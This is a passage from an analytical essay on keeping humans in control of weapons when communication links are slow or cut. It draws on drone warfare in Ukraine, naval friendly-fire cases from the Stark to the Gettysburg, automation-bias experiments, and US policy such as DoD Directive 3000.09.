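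According to CSIS, automatic navigation raises drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS says this makes them three to four times as likely to succeed, but its ranges imply between 3.5 and 8 times. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed with the success rates, but these are estimates, and some of the people who gave them sell the software.

According to the study, one or two drones can also now achieve what used to take eight or nine. This adds little, because it follows from the success rates. A drone that succeeds 12% of the time needs about eight attempts per hit on average, and one that succeeds 75% of the time needs 1.3.

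Jajcay's count allows a rough check of the 70 to 80% figure. Without Russian jamming, his team's success rate would have been about 62%, so to reach 75% the software would also have had to prevent crashes and near misses. That is plausible, since even experienced pilots routinely flew into trees and power lines, but the software could not have fixed the warheads that failed to explode. If the 70 to 80% figure covers only drones whose pilots got close enough to lock on, it is not comparable with a success rate for all sorties.

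One manufacturer, ZIR System, told CSIS that its drones strike within about 90 cm of the chosen point. CSIS's more cautious general assessment is that a drone will probably hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily its most vulnerable part. So drones using the software hit more often, but less precisely than a skilled pilot can.

The equipment can be cheap. Another company, The Fourth Law, offers a module for $50 to $100, or 10 to 20% of the cost of Jajcay's typical sortie. Even if it only doubled the success rate, it would soon pay for itself.

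How well the software copes with decoys is less clear. CSIS says it can recognise decoys that deceive the human eye, but the same study says decoys and camouflage confuse both software and people. CSIS also says engineers must keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its methods, as KataGo's developers had to. In most current drones, though, the pilot chooses the target, so a decoy has to fool the pilot first.

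### How long an advantage lasts

Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official, told Congress in March 2024 that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. He credits this and his other Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling of RUSI (Patt, 2024, *Too Critical to Fail*).

Patt said in written testimony that a radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement, but Defense One (2024) quotes him as saying three weeks. The table lists both estimates with others.

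| Weapon or equipment | Change | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shells | Hit rate falls from 70% to 6% | 6 weeks in writing, "a few months" in speech | Patt |
| Excalibur shells | Hit rate falls from over 50% to under 10% | Several months | Ukrainian assessments, via The Washington Post |
| JDAM bombs | First drop in hit rate after their introduction in February 2023 | Weeks | The same assessments |
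| JDAM bombs | Improved guidance arrives in May 2023 | About 3 months after introduction | The same assessments |
| JDAM bombs | Hit rate reaches a new low in July 2023 | About 2 months after the improvement | The same assessments |
| Drones from the factory where Gray worked | New software | Every night | Gray |
| Drones from the factory where Gray worked | New hardware | Often every couple of weeks | Gray |

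The exact figures are doubtful, but in these cases an advantage lasted weeks or months. One Ukrainian official expected the weapons that still worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year.

The speed of the response depended heavily on who could change the weapon. Patt says that Ukrainian units with their own programmers reach about 50% "efficiency" with their drones, while those that have to wait for a company struggle to reach 20%. Better units may also attract programmers, so faster updates probably don't explain the whole gap.

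Ukrainian officials blamed bureaucracy for slow repairs to American weapons and wanted to talk directly to the manufacturers. A senior American official denied this and said fixes had sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. The JDAM improvement took about as long as the slower software fixes for American warships in the Red Sea.

A 20-second signal delay would hardly matter here, as with the advice to ships in the Red Sea. Distant engineers would be at a disadvantage only if they could not see the damage, handle a captured decoy or get permission to change the software.

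CSIS reports that an enemy can reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes its software much harder to study. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may therefore find it harder to search the software for weaknesses than KataGo's attackers did.

### Steering against warships by satellite

Ukraine's naval drones show how well remote operators can steer while the satellite link works. The drones are small boats with a camera, a satellite link and an explosive charge in the bow. Ukraine had lost almost all of its navy by March 2022. In its first publicly reported attack with these boats, on 29 October that year, they damaged at least two Russian ships at Sevastopol.

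In November 2022 Ukraine struck Novorossiysk, 420 nautical miles from Odesa. In May 2023 its boats hit the *Ivan Khurs*, a Russian intelligence ship, at sea. Two months later, two larger boats, called Sea Babies, struck the bridge between Russia and Crimea. According to Kasapoğlu, Ukraine has destroyed or damaged about 30% of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. That figure seems to include damage by missiles and aerial drones. A list of successful attacks also does not show how many boats were lost on the way.

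Kasapoğlu considers the satellite link more important to this success than the boat itself. Through it, operators on shore could steer throughout the mission and respond to what the camera showed. It also let Ukraine start fighting before anyone could have developed and tested an autonomous boat. This is a practical argument for human control, which did not have to outperform good autonomous software because none existed in 2022.

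The operators were far away but had very little signal delay. Starlink, one of the systems they used, has satellites only a few hundred kilometres up, so signal travel time adds only a few thousandths of a second each way. Even with half a second of delay from equipment, a Sea Baby at its top speed of 49 knots would move only about 13 metres before an order arrived. At that speed it takes 80 seconds to cover the last 2 km, which is enough time for several corrections, whereas a missile closing at 2,000 km/s covers the same distance in a thousandth of a second.

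The boats depend on their satellite link, which Russia might try to cut. Russia attacked the Viasat satellite network in February 2022, around the start of the invasion. Major General Gregory Gagnon of the US Space Force told CSIS that the attack failed to disrupt Ukraine's military command but disconnected 5,800 wind turbines from their remote controllers and cut off thousands of internet users elsewhere in Europe.

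### Attacks deep inside Russia

To attack targets on land, Ukraine's long-range drones must first cross a belt of jammers about 60 km wide along the border. Some drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing sensor data with stored maps. A route may have more than 1,000 waypoints, and planners make many of the decisions before take-off. An operator of one model, the Lyutyi, described mission plans of 15 to 20 pages that set out the flight minute by minute.

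The Lyutyi reverses the arrangement used on an FPV drone. It flies parts of the route by itself, but the final approach is mainly manual, even against a target more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the operators stay in contact with the drone. A refinery doesn't move, but pipes and other structures may block the approach, and a person can choose a path between them.

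Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI estimate that only about one in ten long-range drones reaches its target. Russian air defences shoot many of them down, so the figure can't be used to judge the drones' navigation or their pilots.

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine avoided much of that journey by smuggling drones into Russia and launching them against airbases there. The drones presumably didn't have to fly past the jammers along the border. Schmidt (2025), an investor in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, must be overstating the distance when he puts the bases 5,000 miles from Kyiv, because even Vladivostok, on the Pacific coast, is only about 4,400 miles away.

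Light delay would be trivial at distances on that scale, because a signal takes less than 0.03 seconds to travel 5,000 miles. A pilot in Ukraine could in principle steer a drone over a Russian airbase if there were a link out of Russia that the defenders did not jam. Launching close to the target also shortens the flight, so defenders have less time to react and the drone's software has less to do. This approach is an alternative to the command ship in the 2011 thread, because only the weapons have to go near the enemy.

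### What people still decide

Ukrainian forces have automated parts of attacks much more often than whole attacks. In 2024 they began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one in 200 of the drones Ukraine built that year. The share has probably grown since, because dozens of manufacturers were fitting The Fourth Law's module by early 2025. In Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says that "killer robots" had not yet reached the battlefield.

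People can still control an "unmanned" attack. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely steered ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. In April 2026 Ukrainian units reportedly captured a position with only air and ground drones. These operations show how much remote operators can do without soldiers beside the machines, but not how much of the control was automated.

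By mid-2026 the human role varied from mission to mission. Kasapoğlu writes that people remain directly involved in some attacks, while in others they supervise, give approval or step in only at critical points. In the CSIS study a year earlier, people still chose the target and decided whether to attack, although software might suggest targets. Ukrainian companies wanted to automate more of this, and one was testing software that would find and follow targets by itself. Groups of drones that coordinate their own attacks had been tried only in small experiments.

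More automation could help protect drone operators as well as counter jamming. An operator's radio can give away their position, and Gray points out that the operator may be easier to find and destroy than the drone. Forces News reports RUSI's finding that Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators. If a drone can finish an attack on its own, its operator can stop transmitting sooner, and Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, may lose fewer operators.

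## When crews and automatic defences misjudged the target

Several crews of warships and air-defence batteries have failed to tell an enemy from everyone else, even with almost no signal delay. They were short only of time and information, and a controller light-seconds away would usually have less of both. People still choose most targets in Ukraine, though, and supporters of human control expect them to identify enemies more reliably than software can.

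### The *Stark* waits

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American warship *Stark* near Bahrain with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. According to the timeline on Station HYPO, the crew had more than an hour's notice of the aircraft. Another American ship sent them its track at 20:00, and *Stark*'s captain knew about it five minutes later. At 20:55 he asked why the aircraft wasn't on the radar screen. The operator widened the display's range and found it 70 nautical miles away.

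At 21:02 the aircraft locked its radar on to the *Stark*. A radar operator asked permission to warn the pilot, and the officer in charge of the ship's defence answered, "No, wait." Three minutes later the aircraft turned towards the ship, but the team in the control room missed the turn. The pilot fired the first missile at 21:07. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant vessel. The lookout reported a missile seconds before it hit, but nobody told the defence officer.

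That officer had by then allowed the crew to arm the countermeasure launchers and put the Phalanx gun on standby, but they never fired. The first missile failed to explode, though its fuel burned inside the ship. The second exploded half a minute later. (A reader of the site says that the aircraft was a converted business jet and not a Mirage fighter, as the timeline has it. If so, a lookout who saw it clearly might have worried even less.)

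The crew had seven minutes between the first radar lock and the first hit, but nobody decided that the ship was under attack. Seven minutes is 14 of the 30-second loops in the ten-light-second example, so even an adviser that far away could have told them to arm the gun in time.

### The *Vincennes* sees a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter and shot it down. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at 06:47 when their radar picked up an aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away. They classed it as unknown and began calling it by radio. At 06:50 somebody reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter, although it was transmitting a civilian code. Two minutes later several of the crew wrongly reported that it was descending. The ship fired two missiles at 06:54.

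Two accounts attribute the error to the crew rather than the equipment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Station HYPO's timeline suggests that the crew had the right data but had to identify the aircraft from it themselves.

The crew were working under great strain. One of the ship's guns had broken down, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books fell off the shelves. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that an enlisted sailor had effectively taken over the team from a supervisor he thought weak. The sailor was certain the aircraft was an F-14, and the others accepted his recommendations. The false reports of a descent fitted what they already believed. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff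 called the result a "reasonable performance under the circumstances".

In the Station HYPO essay, Hilger thinks software could have checked airline schedules and recognised the flight as harmless. Somebody in a quiet room could have done the same, even ten light-seconds away, because the crew had seven minutes between detecting the aircraft and firing. Being far from the gunfire might have helped in this case.

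But a distant commander probably approved the shot. The crew told their operational commander at 06:51 that they intended to engage an F-14. Two minutes later they asked for and received permission to fire, presumably from the same commander. The approval was a weak check if the commander knew only what the crew believed about the aircraft. A remote approver needs the evidence itself, such as the civilian code, as well as the crew's interpretation.

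### Patriot batteries shoot down two allies

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, batteries of Patriot missiles, which defend an area against ballistic missiles, shot down an American fighter and a British one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three people died. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the Patriot system had misclassified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it. Fox News adds that the battery had been tracking the pilot's aircraft by mistake.

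Somebody approved at least one of the shootdowns, the one that killed the American pilot, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), reprinted in the AI Incident Database. MIT Technology Review reports that computers at the control station displayed their conclusions to operators as icons. An icon doesn't show the operator how the computer reached its conclusion.

The operators had little other information to rely on. *Identification friend or foe* (IFF) systems send a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft should send a coded reply. The board found that IFF performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. A battery's links to other radars and command posts were also weak, so it could be "very much alone".

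The board's third criticism was that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

A low error rate can do a lot of harm when real targets are this rare. Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 20,000. Over 41,000 flights, that makes about two false alarms. With nine real missiles, two of the 11 alarms, or 18%, are false. This roughly matches what happened, as nine missiles were engaged and two aircraft were shot down. An operator who sees an alarm therefore has much more reason to doubt it than the software's error rate per flight suggests.

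The same arithmetic applies to a missile that has to find a ship among decoys. If the ship releases 20 decoys and the missile's software mistakes one in ten for the ship, it will accept two false targets on average as well as the real one. By contrast, the crew of a ship defending itself in Memphet'ran's space battle could reasonably trust an automatic alarm, because nearly every fast object coming towards the ship would be hostile.

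The board still called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", because it judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

### The *Gettysburg* fires at its own side's aircraft

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a fighter after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other fighter.

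The Navy's 152-page investigation found many faults. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had failed several times and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it was down for about three hours earlier that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

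Observers on the *Gettysburg* thought that all the carrier's aircraft had landed. The crew labelled the two fighters "unknown" and then mistook the first for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The Houthis had fired several of these at the carrier group that night. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped to plan that day's air strikes. The Navy, in a statement quoted by Janes, said the causes included a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues speaking up when they see a mistake.

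At 23:25 GMT the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as an enemy missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. That delay was nearly ten times the loop time of a controller ten light-seconds away. The two missiles were fired about a minute apart, so a quick order might have prevented the second.

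### Three aircraft over Kuwait

The latest confirmed case occurred during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in the early hours of 2 March, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service also attributes the three losses to friendly fire.

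The "air defences" that shot down the F-15s may have been a single Kuwaiti pilot. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles and all of them hit. Iranian drones were attacking Kuwait, and Kuwaiti forces, on high alert, had declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle* adds that analysts thought the damage seen on video looked too light for larger ground-launched weapons.

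CENTCOM said in March that the cause was under investigation. It isn't clear from these accounts whether IFF was working or why the Kuwaitis thought the aircraft were hostile, so it is too early to blame people or equipment. If the report about the pilot is right, having a person fire each missile did not keep the mistake from being repeated after the first and second aircraft.

### Whether more time would have helped

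| Case | Main source of the mistake | Time available | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark* | People did not act on correct warnings | 7 min from radar lock to first hit | Doubtful |
| *Vincennes* | People misread correct data | 7 min from detection to launch | Only if somebody had questioned the first report |
| Patriot | Software misclassified aircraft and people accepted it | Unclear | Probably, with another source of information |
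| *Gettysburg*, first missile | Equipment failed and people did not know | Unclear | Probably, if the crew had used it to ask the carrier |
| *Gettysburg*, second missile | Nobody ordered a cease-fire | About 1 min | Yes |
| Kuwait | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown |

Only the second missile from the *Gettysburg* is a clear case of an error that people could have stopped with a little more time. The captain of the *Vincennes* could hardly have waited much longer. The aircraft had covered 35 nautical miles in six minutes, so it would have covered the last 12 in about two more. If it had been a fighter, it could have attacked sooner. More time might also have achieved little, because the same frightened people would have been answering the same question.

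### Experiments on trusting the machine

The Patriot accidents look like automation bias, but a few accidents can't show how common it is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied whether the adviser was supposedly an AI program or a human analyst, and whether it was well tested or still in testing.

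People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Reliance on AI seems to rise and then fall as knowledge of it increases. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

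Participants who changed their answers weren't necessarily biased, since the advice was often right. It is also reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow a well-tested adviser, and the participants did little better than guess. In practice rounds without time pressure, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated young people from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds and the civilians in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time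 and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. The paper says it counts only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the cadets should have had about 524 rounds with AI advice, including those in which it agreed with them. The paper counts 516, nearly all of them, so it has probably included rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and left the answer alone would then count as having rejected good advice. People do sometimes reject correct information, as happened aboard the *Vincennes*, but this experiment doesn't show that they do so nearly half the time.

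The cadets might also have resisted wrong advice less on a real battery. Their adviser was as likely to be wrong as right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when the machine is almost always accurate. Patriot operators, whose system worked well against missiles, therefore had more reason to stop checking than the cadets.

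The experiment also couldn't test what people do when a machine fails to warn them of a real threat. That happened at a port in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, when American radar did not detect an Iranian drone and no alarm sounded before it killed six soldiers. About 20 minutes before the attack, a loudspeaker had announced the "all clear" and the soldiers had taken off their protective gear, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). It is unclear from the article whether the lack of a radar warning prompted the announcement.

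### The person who approves the shot

Some critics worry that a rushed approver carries the blame without having real control. Suppose the software labels an object as a missile and gives the operator ten seconds to agree, with no second source of information and no time to look for one. People may die if the operator refuses and the missile is real. If the operator agrees and the object is an aircraft, the operator will be on record as having approved the shot, which does more to shield the system's designers from blame than to protect the pilot.

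Kahn and colleagues accept that an organisation's rules can tell people to trust software more than its accuracy deserves, and in such cases they blame the senior officers who wrote the rules. By that standard, much of the blame for the Patriot accidents lies with the operators' superiors, since the Army had trained the operators to trust the system. Horowitz and Kahn also mention the established practice of defaulting to the Patriot's automatic settings.

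The case of the *Gettysburg*'s captain fits the worry less well. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025, although faults unknown to his watch team had contributed to the mistake. But investigators judged that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and he could have chosen not to fire. They didn't blame him alone, writing that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, said that he himself had failed to assess the risk properly.

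Supporters of human approval reply that training and better displays can restore the check. The West Point results are consistent with this but don't prove that training made the difference, because the cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, did much better in the practice rounds (77% against 52%) and took the test three years later. The Patriot's record offers more practical lessons. In his preface to *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study from the Washington research institute CNAS, Paul Scharre recommends drawing on decades of such experience as armed forces adopt more sophisticated autonomous systems.

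Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best displays get people to check the machine's answer for themselves. Explanations that demand a lot of thought can make misplaced trust more likely. For example, a better Patriot display might show an object's measured speed and height beside the word "missile", and a better one on the *Gettysburg* might have warned the crew that IFF was not working.

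These improvements would help distant controllers too, but a display can't show evidence that the missile hasn't collected by the time they have to decide. The controllers could instead give the missile a list of friendly and neutral ships before launch and update it while the link works. The crew of the *Vincennes* needed a similar list for airline flights, and the crew of the *Gettysburg* needed one for returning fighters.

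### The mistakes that nobody records

These cases don't show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because armed forces investigate when a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, but much less often when an operator takes a second look and doesn't fire. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third F/A-18 that night without firing at it, which the public knows only because investigators were studying the other two. A reader of Station HYPO who served in the Persian Gulf recalls that, after American and Iranian forces clashed in 1988, aircraft all over the Gulf turned away when air-defence stations warned them. Some of those warnings may have prevented another shootdown, but nobody seems to have counted them.

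Even the Patriot figures don't give an error rate for the operators, because they omit the number of false alarms the operators rejected. The Defense Science Board would have had the same two shootdowns to investigate whether the software misclassified 20 aircraft and the operators caught 18 of the mistakes (90%), or it misclassified only two and they caught neither.

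## Rules and arguments for human control when the link is slow or cut

Crews have shot down an airliner and their own side's fighters with hardly any signal delay, so the case for keeping people in charge of weapons can't rest on human accuracy alone. Supporters of human control make at least four separate arguments:

- People cope better than software with an enemy who deceives them.
- The law of war calls for judgements that only a person can make.
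- Somebody has to answer for an attack.
- A person can stop a mistake, or a conflict that is getting out of hand.

Delay greatly weakens the deception argument for human control but has little effect on the argument from answerability. Someone can therefore accept that distant people are useless in the last seconds of an attack and still want them in charge of it.

### Fighting a deceptive enemy

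Software is weakest when the enemy picks a trick because it works on that software. The Go program KataGo lost to a ring of stones that an amateur could have spotted, and retraining never fully fixed the weakness. A person who understands what a warship is for may recognise a new kind of decoy.

An enemy may also try to make a missile hit friendly forces or civilians, rather than just miss. In June 2026 US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would keep adversaries from manipulating weapons specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He also asked whether they might use such incidents to deprive the United States of its bases and overflight rights in allied countries. A weak navy could gain more from a decoy that sends an American missile into a neutral ferry than from one that sends it into the sea.

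Critics answer that people are too slow and too few. According to Defense One, Lieutenant General Gainey, the missile-defence commander, expects drone swarms to overwhelm current defences soon and wants systems trustworthy enough to fire without involving a person. But he puts more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people than on automation.

At ten light-seconds, critics of human control are right that a person is too far away to intervene at the end of a missile's flight. The argument for human control still applies between attacks and between software versions, when crews and engineers in the Red Sea and Ukraine did most of their adapting. But at that distance it doesn't support a rule that a person must approve every shot.

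### Judging an attack under the law of war

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Proportionality is the hardest of these requirements for a machine to meet, because it means comparing the harm an attack will probably do to civilians with the military advantage, and that advantage depends on the rest of the war. Sinking a ship brings less advantage if its fleet is about to surrender, and no sensor on a missile can detect that. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such assessments.

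Opponents reply that the missile doesn't need to make these judgements. A commander can weigh the harm before launch, as with an artillery shell, and the software then only has to find the target. But the facts can change during the flight, as they did when the train reached the bridge at Grdelica.

Delay matters less to this argument when the relevant facts change slowly, as many do. Analysts may need days to work out which civilians depend on a satellite network such as Viasat, and a distance of ten light-seconds would add no noticeable delay. The judgement may often be easy in deep space, where there might be no civilians within thousands of kilometres.

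A harder legal question is what "feasible" means for a commander who chose to be far away. Orders cannot travel faster than light, but if the commander could have attacked from closer, or waited until a neutral ship had passed, a critic could reasonably say that the precaution was feasible and the commander gave it up.

### Having someone to answer for it

If a weapon hits a hospital ship, the victims and the government that deployed it need to know who decided what. A machine can't stand trial or explain itself to a parliament. According to Anews, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, when or where, and critics fear that neither the operator, the commander nor the programmers will then be held responsible.

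The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and they remain responsible for their use of AI. Supporters of autonomous weapons see no gap in responsibility, because somebody always orders the launch.

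That order still stands when the link is cut, but the loss of contact changes what we can fairly blame the person who gave it for. A commander is unlucky if he or she fires into an empty region and the missile hits a merchant ship that nobody could have known about. But it is reckless to fire into a shipping lane knowing that the missile will select its own target if it loses contact, even if nothing goes wrong.

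So delay moves the blame to earlier decisions, and often to more senior people, such as those who set the missile's limits or accepted its test results. That might be better than blaming a sailor who had ten seconds to approve what was on a screen. But those people can be held responsible only if the armed forces record their decisions and somebody is willing to investigate a senior officer.

### Stopping a mistake or an escalation

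A weapon keeps going after the reason for using it has gone, unless somebody recalls it. Two automatic forces might also each treat the other's defensive move as an attack, and start fighting before either government knows. Oktenli raises a similar worry in The Space Review, asking whether a machine should be able to make a manoeuvre that could trigger an international crisis.

Critics of human control can point to people who had time to intervene and didn't, such as the officer who was slow to order a cease-fire when the *Gettysburg* was firing at American fighters. Supporters can reply that an unreliable way to stop an attack is better than none, and that governments deciding on a ceasefire usually have hours. In the ten-light-second example, the controllers can still call off the attack if they hear of a ceasefire while the missile is more than 40,000 km, or 20 seconds, from its target.

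Jamming is a worse problem than distance here because it can completely remove the ability to call off an attack. It can also backfire on the side that uses it. If a ship jams an incoming missile's control link and a ceasefire takes effect during the flight, the jamming may block the order to cancel the strike.

### Whether approval before launch is enough

One view is that the four arguments require only a human decision before launch. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the term "loop" implies continuous supervision, which even existing conventional weapons don't have, and that the emphasis should instead be on the judgement of the person who authorises the weapon. It adds that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that a weapon that needs constant supervision would then be of little use.

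The article is right about existing weapons, since nobody supervises a shell in flight. But a shell lands within a minute or two, so a commander's knowledge of what is near the target has little time to go out of date. On a longer flight that knowledge can go out of date, so human control depends more on the limits placed on the weapon.

Suppose a merchant ship near the battle can accelerate at one hundredth of Earth's gravity. In the 25 minutes that the fast missile takes to cover ten light-seconds, the ship could end up about 110 km from where the commander expected it. During the slow missile's flight of more than eight hours, it could end up about 44,000 km from its expected position. If the missile will attack whatever it finds in a certain area, the commander has to be sure before launch that no merchant ship could get into that area. This would often be impossible with the slow missile,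 because ships as far as 44,000 km away could reach the area before it arrives.

If the controllers can keep watching and cancel the attack, the last picture they can act on in the fast case is 30 seconds old at impact, and the merchant ship strays only 44 metres from its predicted course in that time. A slow link would therefore be worth having even if it were useless for steering. When jamming cuts the link, uncertainty about the ship's position grows again from the last message.

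Some of these limits are harder for an enemy to defeat than others. A decoy can match the target description, but it can't change the permitted area or extend the time limit. Limits on area and time are therefore a useful backup where the target description is easy to counterfeit, although an enemy who feeds the missile false navigation signals may lead it outside the permitted area without the missile detecting the error.

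Approval before launch is probably enough for a short flight into an area the commander knows is empty, but it's a weak substitute for a working link on a long flight near neutral ships.

### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 comes close to the view that approval before launch can be enough. Designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the previous version, which did not ban autonomous weapons either.

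A *semi-autonomous* weapon may attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The group can be a particular flotilla but not a type of ship. A missile sent against that flotilla is therefore semi-autonomous even if nobody can communicate with it after launch, whereas one sent to find any destroyer of a given class is autonomous.

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The exceptions include weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they attack only objects and an operator supervises them. The operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A sailor standing near a Phalanx gun might be able to do this, but a supervisor ten light-seconds from an uncrewed ship could not. A distant defensive gun might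 therefore need the full review, even though the military case for letting it act alone is strongest.

The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a legislative provision to make the Pentagon tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

Under the older version of the Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost contact could not select and attack any target an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version no longer contains this explicit rule. A weapon meant to choose new targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous, so the officials who review it could approve it.

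The remaining general rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. It can't get that input in time inside the no-correction distance, or at all under jamming, so in both cases it must break off.

A weapon that gives up whenever it is uncertain would satisfy a lawyer, but the enemy would have a way to defeat it. The directive seems to allow some risk in the other direction, because it requires only that the risk of hitting the wrong target be acceptable, and specifies that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

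The directive also requires testers to try weapons against "adaptive adversaries", and its definition of a failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing or decoys. Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the policy, notes that this list of causes shows how many weaknesses the Pentagon itself recognises. The list is also useful because it means a manufacturer can't excuse a missile that hits a ferry by saying that the enemy tricked it.

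If the expected countermeasures change substantially, the directive requires a new review of the weapon before development and another before use. This makes sense for a missile that will stay in service for 20 years. In Ukraine, where a new weapon may be most effective for only two weeks, the enemy could change tactics again before officials finish a review. The directive does require that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, and how often new reviews are needed will depend on how large a change counts as substantial.

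### Washington orders a new version

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed it.

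The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A missile in its last 60,000 km would not meet this requirement if corrections had to come from ten light-seconds away, but it would if limits set beforehand counted as control. The memorandum doesn't specify whether they do, and the new directive may have to.

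Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change behind the rhetoric, and that the Pentagon had already announced an update of the directive. Other documents suggest a larger shift. Bloomberg reviewed a targeting doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. According to the report, the doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

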